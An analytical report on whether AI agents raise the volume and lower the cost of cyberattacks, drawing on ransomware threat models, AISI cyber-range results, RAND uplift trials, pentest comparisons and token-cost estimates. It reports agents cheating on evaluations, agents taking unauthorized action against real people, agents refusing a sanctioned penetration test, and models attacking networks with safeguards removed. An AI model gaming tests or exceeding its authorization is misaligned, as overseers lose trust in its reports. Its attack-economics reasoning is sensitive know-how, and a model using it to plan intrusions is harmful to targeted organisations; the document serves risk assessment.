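Without AI, the ransomware scenario has 10 criminal groups of about ten people each. Each group makes 200 attempts a year, 6.4 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Total losses are $102 million a year. The scenario is deliberately narrow. The researchers started with about 700 ransomware affiliates and kept only those of the right size that attack such businesses, both steal and encrypt the data, and get in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet.

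The figure of 200 attempts comes partly from a labor calculation. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attempts fail after a day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is a little over four person-days, which they rounded up to five. If six of the ten members work on attacks, they can make six attempts a week. The researchers thought a small group would struggle to organize that many, so they halved the number to three a week, or about 150 a year.

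They also considered whether money would limit the number of attempts and concluded that it would not. Tools cost the group a few thousand dollars a month, and the ransomware supplier takes a share of each ransom. Two other methods gave higher estimates. Working backward from known successes gave 350 attempts, and working from how often a group needs a payout to stay motivated gave 400. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

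This is the labor limit from the formula above, adjusted by judgment. If an AI can solve every task in both benchmarks, the simulated experts' most likely values rise from 200 to about 250 attempts per group, and from 10 to about 18 groups. Most of the extra attacks would therefore come from additional groups, as in an uplift argument.

With agents, SaferAI's own method could give a very different result. If each attempt took a tenth of a person-day instead of five days, the six members could supervise 300 a week. Halving that, as before, for organizational difficulties leaves about 7,800 a year. At the invented price of $500 each, these would cost $3.9 million. A group of this type has about $1 million, enough for 2,000 attempts, so money would become the limit. In SaferAI's estimate, cost set "no limit" only because labor was much scarcer than money.

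The simulated experts expected a small increase because more attacks require more infrastructure and bring more chances of getting caught, and because someone has to check what the AI produces. The human experts thought AI could drastically shorten the technical work, but some also questioned whether groups would want to attack much more often and attract attention. These objections are reasonable, but all except the need for checking concern what a group would choose to do rather than how much labor an attempt takes.

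The figure of 250 is also probably lower than the human experts would have given. For quantities such as the number of attempts, the simulated experts often gave lower estimates than the human experts, by up to 70 percent. Oddly, in two of the nine scenarios, their estimates implied that giving attackers the best AI of 2025 reduced the expected harm, partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

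In SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain why cost plays such a small part. The Google DeepMind framework focuses on the cost of bottleneck stages, but they prefer to estimate how likely each stage is to succeed, because they think this can also reveal bottlenecks and may suit more kinds of risk.

Success rates can show where attacks fail, but not which steps take a long time. In the ransomware scenario, reconnaissance already succeeds 100 percent of the time, so AI can't improve its success rate. But the researchers list one part of it, going through scan results to decide which companies to attack, among the most time-consuming steps. An agent that did this work wouldn't change the probability of success, but it would free the group to make more attempts.

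The companion paper also describes estimates by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that depend on the number of capable people. For instance, they asked how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled more science undergraduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza. Such a model can represent uplift, but it has no obvious way to represent an attacker who runs many attempts at once.

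To compare AI companies' safety thresholds on a common measure, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) divides an estimated $500 billion of yearly harm from cybercrime among ten kinds of attack, each with its own number of attempts, success rate and harm per success. The model does not include the number of attackers, and AI raises the number of attempts by a fixed percentage for each kind of attack, from 2 percent for attacks on critical infrastructure to 20 percent for password phishing.

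If the public has access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, the estimated additional harm is $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues chose the percentages as illustrations and fitted the ten baseline figures to the $500 billion total, so the result demonstrates the method and is not a forecast.

They recognize the problem with fixed percentages, writing that if agents can operate fully on their own, "attack volume may become a function of AI capability rather than actor population". They call their estimates conservative in this respect. For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 5,000 more with it. Three groups like the invented one, each using agents, would be enough to exceed that increase.

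Raising the percentage alone does not solve the problem. Suppose agents added ten times the original number of attempts on large companies, or 500,000. At the model's 60 percent success rate and $4 million of harm per successful attack, the additional damage would be $1.2 trillion, more than twice the harm from all cybercrime in the baseline. Attackers would probably run short of vulnerable companies or ways to collect the money long before that. These limits can be ignored when AI adds only a few percent, but a model in which volume can grow a hundredfold needs something like the cap M.

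Definitions of an attempt also differ between models. Murray and colleagues found a claim of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. By their estimate of the number of criminals involved, each person would have made about 160,000 attempts that year, so the figure presumably includes every phishing email or scan. They count an attempt only when someone uses an exploit against a particular vulnerable system. Multiplying a success rate from one source by a number of attempts from another is safe only if both use the same definition of an attempt.

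### Correlated attempts, falling success rates and defenders who react

The invented example treats attempts as independent, so with 2,000 attempts and a 10 percent success rate, the number of successes would fall between about 170 and 230 in most years. But copies of one agent have the same weaknesses and may all be using the same exploit, so their attempts could succeed or fail together.

In the extreme case, all 2,000 attempts rely on one technique that has a one-in-ten chance of working everywhere and otherwise works nowhere. The average is still 200 successes, but the group gets either 2,000 or none. If it can cash out only 60, the average number that pay falls from about 60 to 6. Correlation is therefore bad for a criminal who wants a steady income. It may also be worse for society than an average of 200 successes would normally be, because 2,000 organizations could need help at the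 same time.

Correlation also limits what an attacker gains by trying the same target again. If each of ten independent attempts had a 10 percent chance of success, at least one would succeed in 65 percent of cases. But if the first attempt failed because the target had no weakness the agent could find, nine more may achieve little.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification. They add up their ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, although criminals use stolen passwords to carry out ransomware attacks. Cheaper password theft could therefore increase ransomware attacks, an effect their total does not capture.

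The success rate would probably also fall as attempts increase, since attackers are likely to start with the easiest targets. Suppose the first 500 attempts succeed 10 percent of the time, the next 500 succeed 5 percent of the time and the last 1,000 succeed 2 percent of the time. The total is 95 successes, compared with 200 at a constant 10 percent. At a 2 percent success rate, an attempt is profitable only if the target is worth more than $34,000, so a sensible group might not make the last 1,000 attempts even if it could afford them.

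For difficult attacks, Anterola and colleagues assume that the attempts AI adds succeed less often than existing ones. In their baseline, 20 percent of attacks that use unknown flaws against well-protected organizations succeed, but only 1 percent of the attempts that AI adds do. They reason that AI would attract less skilled people to these attacks and that most would fail. For easier attacks, they assume that the added attempts succeed more often than existing ones.

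Even the starting success rate is uncertain. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimate uses 60 percent, the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network. Multiplying separate estimates for each stage of such an attack gives 8.4 percent. The estimate leaves this sevenfold difference unresolved. Using the lower figure would reduce the added harm from these attacks from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

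Finally, defenders would notice the attacks. Each failure may leave traces that reveal the method, and the agents fail 1,800 times a year, compared with 30 for the ten operators working alone. Herley made this point about attacks on everyone at once, and it applies more to targeted attacks as their number grows. If defenders learned to block the technique after 500 attempts, the group would have succeeded 50 times and would need a new technique to continue.

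Neither SaferAI's model nor Anterola and colleagues' main estimate includes a response by defenders. Murray and colleagues left it out of SaferAI's model because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues also tested a case in which defensive AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from phishing, common malware, payment fraud and ransomware against smaller firms. In that case, the total fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

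## How much skilled attack work agents do unaided

The threat estimate depends on how often agents succeed and how many human hours each attempt still takes. Two RAND studies from 2026 provide evidence on both, because the researchers gave the same challenges first to people and then to an agent.

### People with chatbots, then an agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the first study. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants, some novices and some with technical training, worked on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks leading to one final goal. Half of them could use leading chatbots of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini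 2.5 Pro.

The chatbots made little difference. On the easiest chain, they raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain, perhaps because the chatbot taught them the basics or encouraged them to keep going. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times as fast. Refusals got in the way for half of the people with a chatbot, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up three or more times.

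These differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them. But the trial could easily have missed a moderate uplift, because dividing 157 people by skill and by access to AI left only a few dozen in each comparison.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then tried the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers stepped in only to work around programs that had stopped responding.

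RAND's researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. A trial of such users would show enormous uplift, although the agent would have done nearly all the work. The agent is substituting for a skilled attacker, and the effect on the number of attacks depends on how many agents each user can start.

The two studies differ in more than who did the work. The chatbots dated from August 2025 or earlier and the agent's models from 2026, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from better models and how much from letting them act. At least one of the agent's successes also had a head start. The researchers saw one model take advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. (Real attackers could benefit in the same way from a network whose owner had only partly cleaned up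 after an earlier break-in.)

Even so, the two RAND studies show the risk of relying on uplift trials. The trial, published in May 2026, found that chatbots gave people little measurable help. RAND's second study found that by April, an agent could already solve all the challenges.

### Measuring tasks in expert hours

RAND's challenges show that an agent can do a particular set of tasks, but not how large a task it can handle. AISI measures this by the length of the tasks an agent can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need, regardless of how long the agent takes.

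AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method. In each task, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. To score a model, AISI runs it on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which it would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

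If this length H doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/D)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete unaided doubles every 8 months. In February 2026, it lowered that estimate to 4.7 months. Tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Results from METR, a research nonprofit that uses a similar method for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

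In spring 2026, the best models hardly ever failed AISI's tasks, so AISI could no longer estimate the task length at which they succeed 80 percent of the time. That estimate requires tasks that a model fails more than 20 percent of the time, and AISI had none. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

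The limit was 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length.

At a doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to 12 hours would take about 26 months, but Mythos Preview appeared about six months after Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend, and AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks, but any resulting errors would have to be very large to explain the difference.

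Cheating may inflate the scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer through a shortcut that exists only in the test has not shown that it can do the expert's work.

An agent that can complete long tasks may still fail at a whole operation. If an operation consisted of ten tasks in a row and an agent completed each with 80 percent reliability, it would finish only 11 percent of operations, unless it could recognize a failure and try something else. Evaluators need a whole network to test whether an agent can do that.

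### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI built two cyber ranges to test how much of an attack agents can carry out unaided. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small corporate network in 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. Cooling Tower has seven steps and ends in an industrial control system, a kind of equipment that Dodson and colleagues found criminals were leaving alone. In both ranges, the agent starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it.

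AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Given 10 million tokens, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. AISI estimated that an expert would need about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. The last ten steps therefore take about three times as long each, on average, as the earlier ones, so counting completed steps overstates how close an agent is to finishing.

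The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives 20 hours for the same attack. It also reports the first complete solution, which Mythos Preview achieved in three of ten attempts. The table shows how quickly these results went out of date.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | 3 of 10 |
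| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

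With ten runs each, chance alone could explain the difference between solving The Last Ones three times and six times. The token limit also partly explains the failures, since AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress. The Decoder reports that no tested model solved the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack that equipment. The later version solved Cooling Tower three times, which suggests that the specialist knowledge Dodson and colleagues described is no longer a reliable barrier, at least in a simulation.

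The 6 of 10 result appears to be the source of Anterola and colleagues' 60 percent success rate for ransomware attacks on large companies. If so, their figure probably overestimates attackers' success, because The Last Ones is a small network with deliberate weaknesses, and the agent doesn't have to break in from outside.

### A better-secured network

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has no deliberate weakness for the agent to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models can find and exploit an attack path on their own in such a network. The security company SpecterOps worked on the network with AISI, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

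The defenses resemble those of a careful company. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and computers, one each for the company, management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and protective software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The agent started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. AISI's only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research computers.

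AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

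GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range. Its median token use was 73.1 million, about 29 times the limit in AISI's older task set. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours. It kept track of the task for nearly two days and reached its goal, although a common reason to doubt that agents could carry out long attacks was that they would lose track.

Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the secured services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers avoid this kind of work, preferring old exploits to the effort of developing new ones.

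Twelve successes in 12 independent runs would put the true success rate above about 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That estimate applies only to Zero Energy. Any weakness the agent found in that network would be there in every run, so the results don't show how it would do on other networks.

The agents also had an unplanned advantage because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively started with a foothold. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately, which should show how much of the agents' success depended on the error.

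Other features made Zero Energy easier than a well-run company's network. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that help guard stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onward, and the agents had only one narrow goal.

Other differences from real attacks made the test harder for the agents. The network was small, with no cloud services, neglected old systems or employees to deceive, so an attacker had fewer ways in. The agents also had no internet access. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", since larger budgets, better tools around the model or a human guide could improve them.

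*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. These figures compare building a test with solving it, so they don't show how long a human expert would need. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

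### Flaws in real products

Irregular worked with OpenAI, the developer of GPT-6 Astra, to test whether agents can find flaws in software that people actually use, which tests on simulated networks don't show. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

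| Difficulty predicted by Irregular | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty don't match what is difficult for this model. A model that fails on one group of targets may therefore succeed on others that people consider equally hard.

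The successes included new zero-days. One, which GPT-6 Astra found in a widely used database system, would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Two others were more limited. An attacker using a flaw in a common browser would need a second flaw to escape the browser's sandbox, which Irregular had disabled. A flaw in a mobile device let an app that could read text messages also change or delete them.

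Irregular concludes that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's result for the same model because the two organizations tested different things. Most of Irregular's challenges involve breaking a single product, and some products are extremely well made. In a company network, an attacker can combine small mistakes across many machines. An agent that can't break the best-protected product may still get into a company that uses it by finding another route.

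### What happens when someone is watching

Nobody monitored The Last Ones or Zero Energy for intruders. AISI noted in its April evaluation that agents were not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. Zero Energy's protective software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated or responded. The results therefore don't show whether the agents could have stayed hidden, kept their access or done damage.

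A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a security team has a chance r in each hour of noticing an intruder and removing it. The chance that an agent can work undisturbed for t hours is

(1 − r)^t

If defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing an intruder each hour (r, a rate invented for illustration), an agent that needs 15.4 hours would finish unnoticed 45 percent of the time. An agent that needs 42.6 hours would do so only 11 percent of the time, although both succeed every time on an unwatched network. GPT-6.2 Astra, at its fastest time of 5 hours and 18 minutes, would finish unnoticed 76 percent of the time. Faster agents can therefore succeed more often against defenders without getting better at hiding. A real team's chance of noticing an intruder would also depend on how much noise the agent made.

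Two tests come closer to a defended network. In one, engineers at AISI used several frontier models in July 2026 to look for weaknesses in a copy of the institute's own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live version. Every model found problems worth fixing. But the models were only looking for misconfigurations, which is easier than completing an attack while a security team tries to stop it.

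*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) studied contests in which each side must attack its opponents while defending an identical set of systems and keeping them running. The researchers deployed attacking and defending agents at the same time. These contests have real opponents, but every participant knows that attacks are under way, whereas a company usually has to discover this first.

Since agents now solve so many undefended tests, Sperisen and colleagues argue that future evaluations should include defenders who detect and counter attacks. They warn that these tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. An agent's success rate against a bank's security team would be a poor predictor of its success against a 50-person company without one. For that company, the existing undefended ranges may be more realistic than a test with expert defenders.

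### Safeguards that were switched off

AISI tested the three models on Zero Energy without OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. The results therefore show what the models are capable of, which may be more than a member of the public could get them to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users, whose activity it monitors.

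The restrictions have improved but are not complete. In OpenAI's tests, which try to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Safeguards also have to recognize an attack. In RAND's second study, Claude Code, a public product, solved all of the challenges with simple prompts. Security students practice on similar exercises, so there are good reasons for a model to help with them, and the result doesn't show that Claude Code would have helped as readily against a real company.

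Safeguards matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. If that gap also applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between March and June 2027. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025, so it has shrunk, but it could grow again if the strongest closed models improve unusually fast.

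### One expert or a team

The tests support the claim that an agent can do a few days of one expert's technical work in an attack. Agents have completed single tasks that take an expert up to 12 hours, and a whole attack that takes an estimated 14 to 20 hours. On Zero Energy, they worked without human help once the run had started. This reduced the threat model's human hours per operation to the time needed to set up the agent and look at the result.

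These tests don't cover everything a skilled attacker does. Someone else chose the target and the goal in every test, so the agent did not have to work out which company was worth attacking. Herley says that is often the hardest part of a profitable attack. The agent also did not have to decide which stolen files were valuable, negotiate a ransom or move the money.

A team working for several months does much more work than The Last Ones requires. RAND's second level of attacker is one professional working for several weeks, and its third is ten professionals working for several months. If "several" means four, with 40-hour weeks and four-week months, these come to 160 and 6,400 hours of labor. The second level is then 8 to 11 times as much work as The Last Ones, and the third is more than 300 times as much. Zero Energy may narrow the gap, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how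 long it takes a human.

Some of those 6,400 hours would be easy to divide among agents. Ten people who each examine a different part of a network are doing ten shorter jobs, which agents could do in parallel. The tests are weaker evidence that agents could replace people who have to keep a single operation going for several months. In that time, a company changes passwords, installs updates and replaces machines, and the attacker has to keep access without drawing attention. Agents left alone for that long might also do things their operator didn't want, which a spy agency trying to stay hidden could not risk. During a routine evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

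Under the detection formula, an intruder has at least an even chance of remaining undisturbed for 90 days only if the risk of detection is no more than about 0.03 percent per hour, less than a hundredth of the 5 percent assumed earlier. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but in Irregular's separate tests of evasion the two models scored 52 and 51 percent, respectively.

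## What an attack costs and how many can run at once

An agent that can do several days of an expert's work will add few attacks if it costs as much as the expert. Published prices are hard to compare because some are per hour of agent work, some per attempt and some per success. If an agent costs w dollars an hour and works t hours on each attempt, an attempt costs w × t dollars. Dividing that by the success rate p gives the cost per success, as in the threat model.

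At $20 an hour, an agent that works for ten hours and succeeds one time in five costs $200 per attempt and $1,000 per success. These figures exclude human supervision and other purchases.

### An hour of agent work

The hourly prices come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). In this trial, ten security professionals and several agents looked for weaknesses in a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours of work.

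The researchers also built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks findings before submission. One version used only GPT-5. The other used several supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. Findings scored higher if they were technically difficult or serious.

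| Participant | Place among 15 | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

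Three more agents found nothing. One stalled, and the other two, including Claude Code, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same models as those two but had no refusals.

The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour and the mixed version $59. Lin and colleagues put a professional at about $60 an hour, based on an average US salary of $125,034. The $59 version came second, although their summary mentions that result within a few lines of the $18 price. The $18 version beat five of the ten professionals. A salary also understates what a client pays for such work, and the participants earned up to $200 an hour.

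Over the ten scored hours, the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $30 per valid finding and the mixed version $66. The professionals, at $60 an hour, averaged $87. But someone has to sort the agents' valid findings from the false ones. For example, ARTEMIS reported successful logins when the site had only sent it back to the login page. If a professional spent an hour checking each submission, both versions would cost about $140 per valid finding, more than the professionals. An attacker can skip the check and try every finding, at the risk of setting off an alarm.

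The hourly prices also exclude the cost of the researcher who watched the agents the whole time in case they did damage. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents.

### An attempt, and a success

In early 2026, a 100-million-token run of Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, cost AISI about $85 (roughly £65) at list prices. The best run in AISI's comparison of models up to February 2026 stopped at step 22 of 32, so there was no cost per successful attack.

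Cheaper models have the same problem. AISI estimated that a run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who needs the whole network can't get it by paying for more runs if the model always gets stuck.

Mythos Preview first completed the range in April 2026, but the blogger Rob Bowley calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) that a human expert would still be cheaper. Bowley started from about $80 for the best Opus 4.6 run. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, which brought the estimate to $400. Bowley raised it to $880 because the last steps are harder and should take more tokens. With three successes in ten attempts, each success would cost $2,900 to $3,500. An expert who needed 14 hours at UK rates of $125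 to $190 an hour would charge $1,750 to $2,625.

Dividing by the success rate was right, since a price per attempt leaves that step out, but the increase from $400 to $880 looks like a mistake. The $80 run had already used 100 million tokens, the same limit at which AISI stopped Mythos Preview. A run should therefore have cost at most about $425 (five times $85), unless Mythos Preview used a more expensive mix of tokens, since providers charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

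The table repeats the calculation with this correction, the later version of Mythos Preview that AISI reported in May, and AISI's newer estimate of 20 hours for a human.

| Case | Cost of a run | Successes | Agent, per success | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley's figures | $880 | 3 of 10 | $2,930 | $1,750–2,625 |
| Corrected run cost | $425 | 3 of 10 | $1,420 | $1,750–2,625 |
| Later version, Bowley's run cost | $880 | 6 of 10 | $1,470 | $2,500–3,800 |
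| Later version, corrected run cost | $425 | 6 of 10 | $710 | $2,500–3,800 |

With the corrected run cost, the agent was already cheaper in April. By May it was cheaper even at Bowley's price. Because the sample was only ten runs, the later version's true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. At 26 percent and $425 a run, a success would cost about $1,620, still slightly less than the lowest human figure.

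In a joint assessment by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the best models succeeded six and seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded once in ten attempts, so a run would have to cost no more than $71 to match $710 per success. These rates are probably also out of date, since Anthropic reports that its later Claude Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across Anthropic's own security tests.

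The human price is the less reliable figure in the comparison because it assumes an expert who never fails and charges consultant rates. The 81 Conti employees on the leaked payroll earned about $1,800 a month, or $11 an hour for a 160-hour month. At that wage, 20 hours cost $225, less than any agent figure in the table. But the affiliates who broke into companies often took 80 percent of the ransom, so $11 an hour would not have hired them. An agent that costs $710 per success would be much cheaper than an affiliate, but it would save nothing over a low-paid employee, if such an employee could do the job.

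GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, AISI's better-secured network, using a median of 73.1 million tokens per run. A run of that length would cost about $310 if we assume its tokens cost as much as Mythos Preview's. Because every run succeeded, the cost per success is the same as the cost per attempt.

### What a larger computing budget buys

An attacker can raise p by letting the agent work longer. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget B doubled:

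p(B) = a + b × log₂(B)

In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent of the time with 50 million. That implies a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling of the token budget. The next table estimates success rates for other budgets inside and outside this range, and assumes that every attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success |
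|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 0 | No successes |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

Cost per success is lowest at about 3 million tokens per attempt. A criminal with thousands of similar targets should therefore give up early and move on, while a spy who needs one particular network may be willing to pay for 50 million. AISI and Irregular measured the same pattern on difficult challenges, where cost per success fell as the budget grew and then rose, presumably because the additional tokens went to runs that were already pursuing a wrong approach. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

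*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found diminishing returns from higher spending on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76 percent with a limit of $0.80 per challenge and 86 percent with a limit of $2.10. Each additional solution cost about four and a half times the average of the earlier ones. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 94 percent at a reported $1.16 per solved challenge. The true cost may be nearer $0.39, because the paper's cost totals seem to cover all three rounds of testing, while the number solved covers only one. Two of those totals are too high for a single attempt at each challenge within the limit.

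*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of complete security tasks on real software, also found that each further increase in time or money brought a smaller gain. Claude Opus 4.5 did relatively badly on small budgets because its tokens are expensive, but it could get the best results on large ones. The cheapest model for an attacker therefore depends on how hard the target is.

Long tasks have a minimum price. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time h that the task takes a skilled person. The relationship is approximately

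tokens ∝ h^k, with k between 0.7 and 1.0

so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones on less than 30 million, and an attacker who divided 100 million tokens among ten short attempts would probably have got nothing. At the current frontier, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the length of task an agent can complete 80 percent of the time from about 2 hours to 14.

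The same formula gives a rough price for bigger operations. RAND's third level of attacker, ten professionals working for several months, came to about 6,400 hours of labor. If 20 hours of work takes 30 million tokens, the formula gives 1.7 to 9.6 billion tokens for 6,400 hours, or $1,400 to $8,200 at Opus 4.6's prices. AISI's looser rule, billions of tokens for a week's work, would mean at least 160 billion tokens and $136,000. These estimates differ by up to a hundredfold and extrapolate far beyond the tasks AISI measured. Even the highest is well below the $1 million that RAND allows such a group, so the doubt is whether agents could do the work at all.

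### Falling prices and the HAWK attack

All of these prices are temporary. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If c₀ is today's price, the price after t years is

c(t) = c₀ / 13^t

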